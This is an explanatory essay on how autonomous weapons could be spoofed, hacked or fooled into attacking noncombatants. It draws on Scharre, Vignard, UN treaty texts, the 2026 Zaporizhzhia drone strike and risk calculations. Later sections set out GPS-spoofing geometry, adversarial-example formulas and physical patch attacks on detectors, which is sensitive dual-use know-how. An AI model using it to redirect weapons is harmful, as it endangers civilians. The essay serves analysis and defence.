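# Spoofing autonomous weapons into attacking noncombatants: the direct and political harms of a compromised military system

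## What is the danger of a compromised autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The Harpy, a long-standing example, is a munition that circles over a wide area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Such a weapon acts on what its sensors and software supply, so an enemy who can tamper with either can redirect it to other targets instead of shooting it down. A compromised system is a weapon that still functions but whose behaviour an adversary has altered, by any means. It may attack civilians or its owner's troops while operating under its owner's flag.

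The argument that this is a distinct danger runs as follows:

1. An autonomous weapon selects its targets from data: sensor readings, a position, stored images, and the rules or trained model that turn these into a decision to attack.
2. An adversary can alter the data, or the software that processes them.
3. The weapon has no means of recognising that its instructions have become senseless.
4. An adversary can therefore turn it on its own side or on noncombatants.
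5. The owner then bears a political cost besides the deaths, because the weapon that did the killing belongs to the owner.

An autonomous weapon works from data, almost by definition. The US military's official view is that an enemy can interfere with that data or with the software. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted in a review of the Pentagon's policy directive on autonomy in weapons that it still lists enemy cyber attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, as it did in 2012.

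The claim about senseless instructions is the most important, but it is easy to overstate because designers can build in checks. Paul Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, describes one in C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds over American bases. C-RAM automatically marks out a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. But such a check is also software that depends on data, so tampering that reaches the data can defeat the check too. The machine lacks the wider knowledge of the situation that a person would use to recognize an absurd order.

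An enemy who jams an autonomous weapon or makes it crash gains something, but making it attack the wrong people takes a further step. The enemy must control the weapon's error well enough to direct it at a particular wrong target. The political harm depends on how publics, allies and governments react, which engineering evidence cannot establish.

A compromised autonomous weapon can cause direct harm and political damage. Direct harm is the death, injury and destruction the weapon causes. If the victims are the owner's own or allied troops, the attack is fratricide. Political damage is the resulting loss of support, alliances, legitimacy or freedom of action, or an escalation of the conflict.

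### Weapons, victims and human control

A weapon is usually defined as autonomous if it picks the particular target itself, so even a very simple weapon can qualify. Scharre compares two weapons that hunt radars. The HARM, an American missile, homes in on radars by itself, but it flies for only about four and a half minutes, so a pilot has to fire it at a radar whose position is already known or suspected. The Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours, so its operators need to know only the general area where radars are likely to be, and the munition finds one. Scharre therefore classes the HARM as semi-autonomous and the Harpy as autonomous, although both could in principle use the same seeker.

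Noncombatants are people whom nobody may lawfully attack: civilians, medics, prisoners, and wounded or surrendering fighters. The customary law of war requires parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants, and it does not count medical personnel as combatants. *Commentary of 2016 Article 3* (2016) explains Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which covers wars within a single country. The article requires humane treatment of people who take no active part in the fighting, including soldiers who have laid down their arms and those whom sickness, wounds or detention have taken out of the fighting. A soldier can therefore change from a lawful target to a noncombatant within a minute, while wearing the same uniform, and an autonomous weapon would have to detect that change from sensor data.

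People can keep three degrees of control over a weapon:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. C-RAM does its own aiming, but it fires only after an operator has verified that the object is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself and a person can only interrupt. The Aegis and Patriot air defence systems have modes of this kind, for moments when missiles arrive faster than people can approve each shot.
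- With a human out of the loop, nobody can do either in time. The operators of a Harpy can decline to launch another, but they may have no way of recalling one that is already in the air.

These labels describe a design, and practice can fall short of it. Scharre compares nominal supervision to giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic, which creates only an illusion of control. He uses the term "damage potential" for how much a failing weapon can destroy before a person corrects it.

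### Hacking, spoofing and behavioural hacking

An enemy can reach the weapon's decisions by several routes, and Scharre's vocabulary for them has become common.

Hacking means breaking into a system through its software, stored data or command link. It becomes a takeover when the intruder gains control of a weapon that still works. Vice's *When the Killer Robots Arrive, They'll Get Hacked* reported an extreme military example from Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the New America think tank, who in 2015 described an intruder recoding all American systems as Chinese ones.

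Spoofing means feeding a system false data so that it acts on them. For example, a drone that receives counterfeit satellite-navigation signals computes a false position and flies accordingly. Singer described changing a drone's GPS location as a simple hack that the US Department of Homeland Security and some college students had already managed. In Scharre's terms, this is spoofing when the false position comes from outside, because nobody has to enter the drone's software. Securing the drone's computer is therefore not a sufficient defence, since even a perfectly secure computer can receive a false signal.

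In behavioural hacking, the enemy learns how a system responds and supplies a genuine stimulus that produces the response the enemy wants, without breaking in or feeding the system false data. Suppose a drone may shoot in self-defence whenever it loses its radio link, a rule Scharre discusses as "fail-dangerous". An enemy who knew the rule could cut the link and provoke the drone into firing. Scharre gives a real example from finance. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market using high-frequency trading algorithms. A regulator held this conduct partly responsible for conditions that led to the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. Other research points to a mixture of causes, so it is unclear how much the suspected manipulation of automated systems contributed to the crash.

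### Where the argument came from

The Department of Defense had already addressed this danger in its November 2012 directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive required weapons to be robust enough that malfunctions would rarely cause unintended attacks or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". It named spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

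At a 2015 conference on the future of war, Singer said that someone who gets into a weapon's software can make it "do things other than the operator wants it to do". An attacker can redirect a computerised weapon in flight, which was never possible with a bullet or an arrow. Singer also argued that a computer would carry out a nonsensical order that a person would question. Missy Cummings, an engineer who spoke at the same event, thought the prospect remote because artificial intelligence was not good enough to take the decision away from a drone's operator. That was a fair objection at the time, but it was about whether such weapons would exist and did not address Singer's point about hacked computers.

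In April of the same year, Scharre explained in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* that autonomy makes a takeover more useful to an attacker. A cyber attack might ground a modern fighter aircraft, but an enemy would struggle to fly it with a pilot in the cockpit. To use a remotely piloted drone, the enemy would have to reproduce its controls. With an autonomous weapon, the enemy need only alter the high-level guidance, and the weapon carries out the rest itself. A software "kill switch" would help only while the communications link held and the weapon still responded to commands. Scharre listed fratricide, civilian casualties and unintended escalation as possible results.

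The 2016 study developed this into a general account of risk and added that adversaries would have strong incentives to turn such weapons on friendly forces. Soldiers have some natural resistance to this. They might well ignore a radio order to attack their own side as a clumsy ruse, and dismiss target coordinates that matched their own base as an error. Scharre's best-known illustration is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had misled the satellites. No enemy caused that false alarm, but it shows the kind of judgment that a deceived machine would lack. People do not always exercise that judgment either. The same study describes a Patriot crew in 2003 who approved their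 system's mistaken identification of a friendly aircraft, so a human operator may not reliably catch a weapon's errors.

Scharre's chief concern was fratricide. In 2017, Kerstin Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave more prominence to attacks on civilians. It raised the possibility that an adversary could subvert an autonomous weapon to attack critical infrastructure, civilians, or the forces that had deployed it and their allies. The paper also added attacks on machine learning to the list of ways to compromise a weapon. An enemy might tamper with the examples a model learns from, or alter an image slightly so that the model misclassifies it while a person notices nothing odd.

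Vignard also saw that the owner might be slow to discover that a weapon had been compromised. Operators who have lost contact with it cannot check whether it is behaving properly. Those who are still watching may mistake the effects of tampering for a sound but unexpected decision, because learning systems sometimes make surprising moves that turn out to be good, as the Go program AlphaGo did in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol.

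This early literature contains little about political harms. Vignard predicted that the military would suffer a "debilitating loss of trust in autonomous systems" and ground a whole class of weapons while investigators worked out whether a malfunction, a human error or an attack had caused the incident. The escalation in a crisis that Scharre described is a larger harm, but neither writer examines what happens to alliances or public support once a country's weapon has killed civilians. The two works are also not independent, since Vignard takes the definitions of spoofing and behavioural hacking from Scharre word for word. Their case is coherent and rests on known weaknesses of computers, but neither reports an enemy actually turning a weapon on civilians in this way.

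The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the armed services to make weapons that use artificial intelligence resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" and to monitor them for changes that would weaken their resistance to interference. This is evidence that officials take the threat seriously, but it does not establish how often an attack would succeed.

### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

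When Scharre wrote in 2015, no government had publicly said it was building autonomous weapons. On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian news outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, gives reasons to believe that onboard software chose the target.

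The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside drones of this type. The module from the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images it used to navigate and examine code that they said showed which kinds of target it could recognise. They said an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and as it approaches, the software picks out a target there, probably propane tanks in this case. The drone missed and, according to The Insider, exploded close by after failing to get round a building near the station.

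This evidence comes largely from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two such drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each, but the published investigation does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. warns of 'moral red line' on killer robots*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell cited the same features, the missing antenna and the computer with its pretrained target categories. The newspaper described the three as apparently the first noncombatants killed by autonomous weapons. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports more narrowly that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The three may not be the first people killed by autonomous weapons, since the Los Angeles Times also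 cites a Ukrainian official's statement that a one-off test of fully autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers two years earlier.

Whether the drone fits the strict definition is debatable. Scharre counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks fixed targets that people have authorised beforehand, and people chose the petrol station. But the software apparently chose what to hit within it, and without a radio link nobody could have approved or stopped that choice, so the human was out of the loop on any reading.

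No one has reported spoofing, hacking or any other manipulation at Zaporizhzhia. The drone seems to have flown where its operators sent it and searched for the kind of object its makers had trained it to find. The strike therefore supports the premise that weapons now in use select targets from data, but it is not evidence that an enemy has redirected one.

If a drone has no antenna, an enemy cannot take it over by radio in flight, but its owner cannot call it back either. Scharre considered cutting the radio link as a defence against hackers and thought it a strange choice, because malicious software could still enter during maintenance and the owner would lose any chance of regaining control. The camera also remains a route of attack. Some of these drones fail to explode, so an enemy who recovers one with an unencrypted module can learn what the weapon looks for and use that to deceive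 it.

Electronic warfare has encouraged this reliance on cameras. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports Ukrainian intelligence's assessment that another Russian model, the V2U, compares live images with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukraine has disrupted satellite navigation so effectively. In Zaporizhzhia, residents have responded to the cameras by covering gas tanks with slanting plastic sheets so that the software will not recognise their shape, according to *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur. The sheets conceal a real target rather than presenting a false one, as spoofing would.

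## Why is manipulation counted separately from physical attack?

An enemy who shoots down an autonomous weapon deprives its owner of the weapon and whatever its mission would have achieved. An enemy who manipulates the weapon can do the same and also influence what it attacks next, so the owner can suffer more than the loss of the weapon and its mission. If a military combines the two risks into one figure for "weapons lost", that figure hides the risk of manipulation, which is rarer and more dangerous.

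The distinction depends on what the weapon does after the attack, not on whether the enemy used explosives or code. Stuxnet, a malicious program, destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility by making them spin out of control, as Vignard recalls. The method was digital, but it belongs with physical attack because it left the owner with broken machines, much as a bombing would. An electromagnetic pulse that burns out a drone's circuits belongs there too, because the drone stops working. Fitting a doctored component during maintenance requires physical access to the weapon, but it counts as manipulation because the result is a compromised system.

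### How the effects differ

Unlike a destroyed weapon, a compromised one can still do harm because it has its fuel, sensors and ammunition. In Scharre's most extreme case, it goes on attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty, possibly over a wide area. Its damage potential depends on how dangerous its task and surroundings are and on how long it takes someone to intervene. When an American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, its operators were beside it and could disable it before it killed anyone else, as Defense One pointed out. Nobody can do that with a munition circling over enemy territory. The difference between manipulation and destruction is greatest for weapons that can fire repeatedly, since a deceived Harpy, which has one warhead, makes only one wrong attack.

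Destruction is also usually noticed, because the link goes dead, the weapon fails to return, or somebody finds the wreckage. A compromise can stay hidden for a long time. Vignard contrasts a physical strike with malicious code, which an intruder can leave dormant in a weapon and trigger without warning. Heartbleed, a flaw in many of the world's computer systems, existed for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. Vignard also cites an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and repairs them. These figures describe computers in general, and flaws in weapons may last for more or less time. The contrast is weaker for a drone without a radio link, because its owner learns little about its fate either way. Even then, the owner can notice that drones are missing, but may keep launching compromised ones.

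Manipulation is counted separately because defences against one kind of attack give very little protection against the other. Encryption does not stop a shell, and although armour, speed and dispersal over many bases make weapons harder to destroy, they don't change what a camera sees or a receiver picks up. A false navigation signal reaches every unprotected receiver within range, however thick the metal around it. Dispersal may even make things worse, since operators find it harder to supervise weapons scattered over a large area. Vignard adds that a long deployment out of contact gives an enemy more time to find and exploit a weakness, while the owner may have no way to repair the software or recall the weapon.

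A shell that hits one drone does not damage the rest of the fleet, but a manipulation that works on one weapon may work on others of its type, because they usually run the same software and therefore have the same flaws. Varying the software could reduce this risk. Vignard notes, however, that weapons built to different designs are harder to make work together and may interact in unforeseen ways.

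Finally, manipulation can hide who carried it out. A missile leaves fragments, and radar may have tracked it from its launch site. A false signal ends when someone switches off the transmitter, and the wreckage at the scene belongs to the weapon's owner. An enemy who manipulates a weapon can therefore make it appear that someone else did the killing, which shooting the weapon down would not achieve. The enemy may still be identified, because intruders leave traces in software and other receivers may have recorded the signal.

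### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the separation can matter. Its numbers are invented and describe no real weapon.

Suppose a mission can end in three ways. The weapon may complete it, which is worth B to the owner. The enemy may destroy the weapon, with probability d, and the owner loses L. Or the enemy may compromise the weapon, with probability c, and the owner loses the weapon and also suffers an added harm H, which covers the people and property it attacks and the political consequences. The expected value of a mission, meaning the average result over a great many of them, is:

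(1 − d − c)B − dL − c(L + H)

Suppose the benefit of a successful mission is B = 1, the loss of the weapon is L = 2, and the added harm of a compromise is H = 500. The loss of the weapon is then twice the benefit of a successful mission, and the added harm of a compromise is 250 times the loss of the weapon.

| Chance of destruction (d) | Chance of compromise (c) | Expected value per mission |
|---|---|---|
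| 0.10 | 0 | 0.700 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.850 |
| 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.197 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.347 |

Halving the chance of destruction, d, from 0.10 to 0.05 raises expected value by 0.15, because each weapon saved is worth 3, counting both the weapon and its completed mission. A one-in-a-thousand chance of compromise lowers expected value by 0.503, more than three times as much. When d is 0.10, the enemy destroys a hundred weapons for every one it compromises, but the compromises still cause a greater total loss.

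With these numbers, a design change that halved physical losses would not be worth making if it caused more than about three additional compromises per ten thousand missions. Replacing a remote pilot with onboard software might be such a change. The drone would no longer crash when the enemy jammed its link, but no one would be there to notice if it picked an absurd target.

The result depends on H. If H is zero, compromise is just another way of losing a weapon, and a 0.001 chance of it adds an expected loss of only 0.003. If H is 147, that expected loss equals the gain from halving d. Since H is an average over all compromises, it depends on how many of them end in an attack on the wrong people. Many compromised drones might come down in a field. If only one in ten produces a harm of 500, H falls to 50 and the expected loss to 0.053, about a third of the gain from halving d. So the case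 for worrying more about manipulation depends on how well an enemy can steer the weapon's error and how heavily the deaths and their political effects weigh. The formula can supply neither, and putting civilian deaths on the same scale as mission success is itself a moral choice.

The chance of compromise is also much harder to estimate than the chance of destruction. A military can count the weapons it has lost to enemy fire, but not the flaws an enemy has found and kept secret. Defense One similarly notes that testers can harden a system only against risks they know of. A clean record is weak evidence of security, because if the true chance were 0.001 per mission, 1,000 missions would still pass without a compromise about 37% of the time.

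### Two hundred copies of one flaw

The formula covers one mission at a time, and a fleet can behave quite differently from a single weapon. If each of 200 weapons has a 10% chance of being destroyed, and the losses are independent, they cluster around 20 and fall between 12 and 28 about 95% of the time. A commander can plan for that by sending more weapons.

If all 200 weapons share a flaw, and there is a 0.1% chance that an enemy uses it, then either none of them or all 200 will be compromised. The average number compromised is 0.2, the same as if each weapon had an independent 0.1% chance of compromise. But with independent chances, the fleet would suffer at least one compromise about 18% of the time, two or more less than 2% of the time, and all 200 together practically never.

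With the invented values above and 10% of the weapons lost to enemy fire, the fleet with the shared flaw gains about 140 in 999 of 1,000 cases and loses about 100,400 in the remaining one. The average is about 39, though no single case produces that result. Sending more weapons does not help, because every extra weapon has the same flaw.

When weapons fail separately, the first failure also warns the owner, who can then ground the other 199. The owner gets no such warning if all 200 turn at once. Scharre calls this outcome mass fratricide when the weapons turn on friendly forces, and lists hacking, behavioural manipulation, software errors and unexpected interactions with the surroundings among its possible causes. An ordinary bug can therefore affect a whole fleet too, but an enemy who holds a usable flaw can save it for the day when it will do the most damage. Years of uneventful service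 before then are little evidence that the fleet is safe.

An enemy who finds a software flaw may not be able to manipulate every weapon in a fleet, because some will be in storage, out of range of a false signal or running an older version of the software. The enemy might also use the flaw on just one weapon, to keep the owner from discovering and repairing it.

### The distinction in UN documents

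Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Vignard reports that when the treaty's members set up a formal group of experts on autonomous weapons in late 2016, they also asked for more attention to the "risks posed by cyber operations".

In November 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, listed in an annex to its *Final report* (2019). Under the sixth, states that develop or acquire new autonomous weapons should consider how to secure them physically, how to protect them by other means such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", whether terrorist groups might acquire them, and whether they might proliferate. According to the disarmament organisation Article 36 (2019), experts had finished the list at the end of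 2018, and the 2019 version added only one paragraph, on the interaction between people and machines.

The principle clearly treats hacking and spoofing as outside physical security, but it less clearly separates manipulation from destruction. In a list that also covers terrorists and proliferation, "physical security" most naturally means guarding weapons against theft and tampering, not protecting them from enemy fire. Vignard's contrast between a physical strike and dormant code is closer to the formula's distinction. The principle also requires little. States "should" consider these matters, but the document sets no standard for how secure a weapon must be, and the experts affirmed the whole list without prejudice to later discussions. US Directive 3000.09 is more specific and requires the armed services to make weapons resilient against spoofing.

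Later UN drafting moved away from naming the threat. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, contains no separate item on hacking or spoofing. Under the draft, states would restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. They would also make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself. In the formula, these measures reduce H and leave c unchanged. This is sensible when nobody knows c, since a limit of two attacks within a small area contains the damage whether the cause is an enemy or a bug. But, like the "kill switch" that Scharre discussed, these measures can fail if the tampering reaches the software behind them. Another provision would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention,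 for example through machine learning, but it does not mention an intruder changing them.

The experts adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair said it included a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening it. An owner needs traceability, in the form of records of a weapon's inputs and decisions, to tell manipulation from malfunction. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's members agreed to spend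 two more years developing an instrument and left its legal force undecided. They could still restore an explicit requirement on hacking and spoofing.

### Decoys and ruses

Armies have always deceived one another, so one might doubt that deceiving machines needs its own category. Soldiers shoot at dummy tanks, follow false orders and fire on their own side in confusion. Scharre grants that people kill friendly troops and civilians by mistake, and that they also commit atrocities on purpose.

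As the objection says, manipulation is not unique to autonomous weapons. An artillery crew given false coordinates also fires normally but hits the wrong place, and the same formula applies to it with different numbers. This is a reason to count deception separately from destruction for crews as well.

Most decoys only cause waste. When a dummy tank attracts a missile, the other side loses the missile and an opportunity. H is close to zero, so the missile can be counted as if it had been shot down. The separate category covers deceptions that redirect fire onto people the weapon's owner did not mean to attack, which are usually harder for an enemy to arrange.

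Autonomy makes a successful trick easier to repeat. A ruse that fools one crew may fail on the next, who are more suspicious or have heard about the first. Identical software generally responds the same way to the same input, so an enemy who finds an input that works can keep using it until the owner changes the software. The trick is harder to repeat exactly in the field than in a laboratory, because light, weather and viewing angle vary. Identical software also helps the defender, since one correction fixes every weapon that can receive it, while an army has to retrain its soldiers. Which side gains more depends largely on how quickly the owner notices the trick.

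### Captured weapons

Capture is a more serious problem for the distinction, because a recovered drone can help an enemy deceive the ones still flying. The unencrypted module from Zaporizhzhia gave Ukrainian experts that kind of opportunity, and the American RQ-170 drone that Iran captured in 2011 may have given Iranian experts the same. Physical losses can therefore raise the chance of compromise, but the formula treats d and c as independent.

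The effect could be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 weapons brought down reveals a flaw that the enemy then uses against a whole fleet of 200. Compromising the fleet causes a loss of 200 × 503, or 100,600, so each weapon brought down adds an expected loss of 10.06 to the direct loss of 3. The main reason to keep the enemy from capturing a drone would then be to protect its software rather than the drone itself. A self-destruct charge could be worth fitting even if it sometimes destroyed a drone that its owner might have recovered.

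The owner has to assess the two risks together but still needs a separate number for each, because a single combined figure would hide how one contributes to the other. Vignard saw a similar problem in diplomacy. When the 2017 paper appeared, UN expert groups were discussing cyber operations and autonomous weapons in different forums, with different officials and almost no contact, and were likely to neglect how the two interact. Vignard still advised against merging the discussions, because much of the cyber debate is about questions that physical weapons do not raise, such as what "territory" and "armed attack" mean when an operation is intangible.

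## How can false signals and images change what a weapon attacks?

Suppose a military sends a drone to search the area around a fuel depot and attack an enemy truck. The drone's software first works out where the drone is (position). It then finds possible objects of interest in the camera image (perception) and labels each one, for example as a "truck" or "bus" (classification). Finally, it applies a rule that uses the label, the position and any other conditions to determine whether to attack (engagement). One neural network often does both perception and classification.

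An enemy can interfere at every stage. A counterfeit navigation signal makes the weapon miscalculate its position. A printed pattern can make the software overlook an object, detect one that isn't there, or mislabel a real one. An enemy who knows the engagement rule can also trigger it without false input, by arranging a real event that satisfies it.

Each stage uses the previous stage's output as if it were correct, so an early error carries through to the end. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, Arthur Holland Michel of UNIDIR describes how spoofing or bad data could lead a reconnaissance drone to report wrongly that an area probably contains no civilians. Soldiers who act on the report would not necessarily know it was faulty, and might have no time to check.

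### Counterfeit positions

A satellite-navigation receiver finds its position by timing signals. Each GPS satellite, about 20,000 kilometres up, broadcasts its location and the exact time of transmission. The receiver measures the signal's delay and multiplies it by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. With four distances, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of one microsecond changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

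The receiver has few ways to distinguish a counterfeit signal from a real one, because the format of civilian GPS signals is public and the signals carry no proof of origin. They are also so faint at ground level that a modest transmitter nearby can overpower them with signals that have the same format but different timing. The receiver then solves the same equations and calculates a consistent but false position. Jamming, by contrast, leaves the receiver unable to calculate a position, which the weapon's software can detect.

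Armed forces encrypt their navigation signals, which stops an enemy from forging them, but the enemy may still be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a delay. Many weapons also have inertial sensors, which track movement from acceleration and can expose a sudden jump in position. A gradual shift is harder to detect because the inertial estimate drifts over time.

For a weapon sent to fixed coordinates, a position error becomes an equal target error in the opposite direction. Let g be the target's coordinates, p the weapon's true position and e the error, so that the receiver reports p + e. The guidance software steers until the reported position equals g. At that moment:

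p = g − e

If the receiver reports positions 300 metres too far east, the weapon comes down 300 metres west of its target.

To choose the victim, an enemy must know where the weapon is going. Bringing it down on a place v requires an error of e = g − v, which the enemy can't work out without knowing g. An enemy who doesn't know g can still push the weapon 300 metres off course, but can't choose whether it lands on a field or a block of flats. Spoofers already disturb the navigation of ships and airliners near war zones, which takes much less knowledge than directing a particular weapon at a particular building.

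If the weapon searches for its own target, a false position moves the search area, but the camera must still find something suitable there. That may not be difficult, because the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently looked for objects such as propane tanks, which are found at civilian petrol stations as well as military depots. A drone like the V2U compares the ground with stored photographs and does not depend on satellite signals, so an enemy would have to deceive its camera instead. Position data from other sources can also be falsified. In an example from Popular Science, an autonomous scout takes its location from a mobile phone mast, receives false data from an enemy and marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers.

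### Adversarial examples

To an image model, a picture is a list of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model misclassifies it. The standard way to find one is to solve this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t

Here x is the original image, δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, f is the model and t is the class the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the model output t. If any wrong answer will do, the condition becomes f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

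The change to an image can be very small because it is spread over many pixels. A simplified model might multiply every pixel value by a weight and add up the results to get a score for "truck". A small colour image has about 150,000 values, each between 0 and 1. If the weights average 0.01 in size, and the attacker shifts every value by 0.004 in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 6. That could change the decision, even though each shift is only about one step on a 256-step brightness scale, which is too small for anyone to see. Real networks are more complicated, but many small changes can add up in them too.

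A change computed for one digital image often stops working when a camera sees the object from another angle or in different light. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, got round this by searching for a surface pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise E[log P(t | v(x′))] − λE[d(v(x′), v(x))]

Here x is the object's original surface, x′ is the altered surface, and v is a random view with its own distance, angle, lighting and camera noise. P(t | v(x′)) is the probability the model gives to the wanted class t, and E is the average over views. The function d measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets the penalty for that difference.

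The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. A standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised a turtle in 2. A baseball with a pattern designed to be classified as "espresso" got that label in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier recognised the unaltered prints every time. The researchers had picked "rifle" and "espresso" at random, so the method did not rely on the objects resembling their false labels. However, they had full access to the classifier's internal workings. Each photograph also showed a single object, whereas a weapon's software has to find a small object in a wide scene.

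### Hiding a target and creating one

The turtle was a harmless object that a model labelled as a weapon. Much of the research on detectors instead tries to hide a real object. *SwitchPatch* (2025) calls the first kind of attack an "appearing attack" and the second a "hiding attack". According to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), hiding an object usually just disrupts a service, while forcing a chosen label lets an attacker cause specific damage, such as making a self-driving car speed up at a stop sign.

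Hiding a tank from an autonomous weapon protects the tank, but to make the weapon attack an ambulance, an enemy has to make the ambulance look like a target. If the weapon checks for civilians before it fires, hiding them from it can also contribute to their deaths, because the check may no longer stop the attack. Even then, the weapon fires only if it classifies something nearby as a target.

Making a model give a specific wrong label usually takes a larger change to its input than causing any error at all, and never a smaller one. Every change that turns "ambulance" into "tank" causes an error, but many changes that cause an error produce "bus" or no label at all.

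*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) found that making software give an object a specific wrong label can be harder than hiding the object. Reifschneider digitally added printable patches to pictures of explosive drone boats, to test whether they could hide the boats from shore-camera software or make it label them as harmless fishing or recreational boats. The patches hid up to 29% of the boats that the software had previously detected, and 5–8% when the patch was designed for a different type of model. None of 420 attempts changed a hostile label to a harmless one. Such a change would have protected the attacker's boat rather than endangered anyone else's, but making a civilian boat look hostile would also require a specific wrong label.

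The result does not carry over to all objects and models. Reifschneider used a method that earlier researchers had used to make a detector label cars as buses in over 90% of both digital and physical trials. A car may be easier to confuse with a bus or a military truck than a drone boat is with a fishing boat.

*DiffSign*, the method in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), generates images that a car's software reads as traffic signs, though only 21% of people in a survey took them for normal signs. The images fooled commercial sign-recognition systems in cars from leading brands, and the false sign appeared on the dashboard.

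Radar is at risk as well as cameras. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) describes attacks on software that finds objects in radar images. The attacks caused missed objects, low confidence and many false alarms. *ODPure* (2026) explains that an enemy with access to the training data can also build such faults into the model beforehand (data poisoning), including "ghost" detections in empty space.

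### Printed patterns seen from the air

A pattern meant to fool a drone must still work when it is printed and filmed in sunlight, from a distance and at changing angles. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed patches in the Mojave Desert. They fixed patches about 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep, placed others on the ground along its route, and filmed by drone, mostly from about 120 metres. When they inserted the patches into images digitally, the software detected many nonexistent objects inside the patch and sometimes missed real ones nearby. But in 22 video sequences, they found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

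The most likely reason is scale. In a digital test, resizing the patch or the background to 89.5% of its original size removed the effect completely. Printed patches still produced false detections in close-up phone pictures, so printing had not ruined them.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) had more success with images taken from a lower height. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, they put printed patches on real cars and cut the detector's confidence that a car was present by 25% to 85%, depending on the car and the conditions. This hides a car only if the confidence falls below the detector's threshold for reporting an object.

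Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with strips laid around it. In digital tests, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof patch by 73%. In footage taken from about 40 metres up, the roof patch did better, cutting confidence by 66–80%, compared with 57% and 25% in two tests of the strips. This is probably because a roof patch moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips weaken their effect. Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues for the physical results, which cover the same number of frames, so they appear to come from the 2021 experiment and are not independent confirmation of it.

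The newest physical test is much smaller and found no effect in the range it was meant to cover. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours their printer could reproduce and designed a decal within those limits. They took paired photographs of two die-cast model vehicles, with and without the decal, at distances that corresponded to a drone at normal height. The decal hid the vehicle in none of the 21 pairs that fell within the simulated range of 19 to 63 metres. That is too few pairs to rule out the 12.1% success rate from their simulations, since even a true rate of 13.3% would produce 21 failures in a row 5% of the time. They warn against treating the result as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

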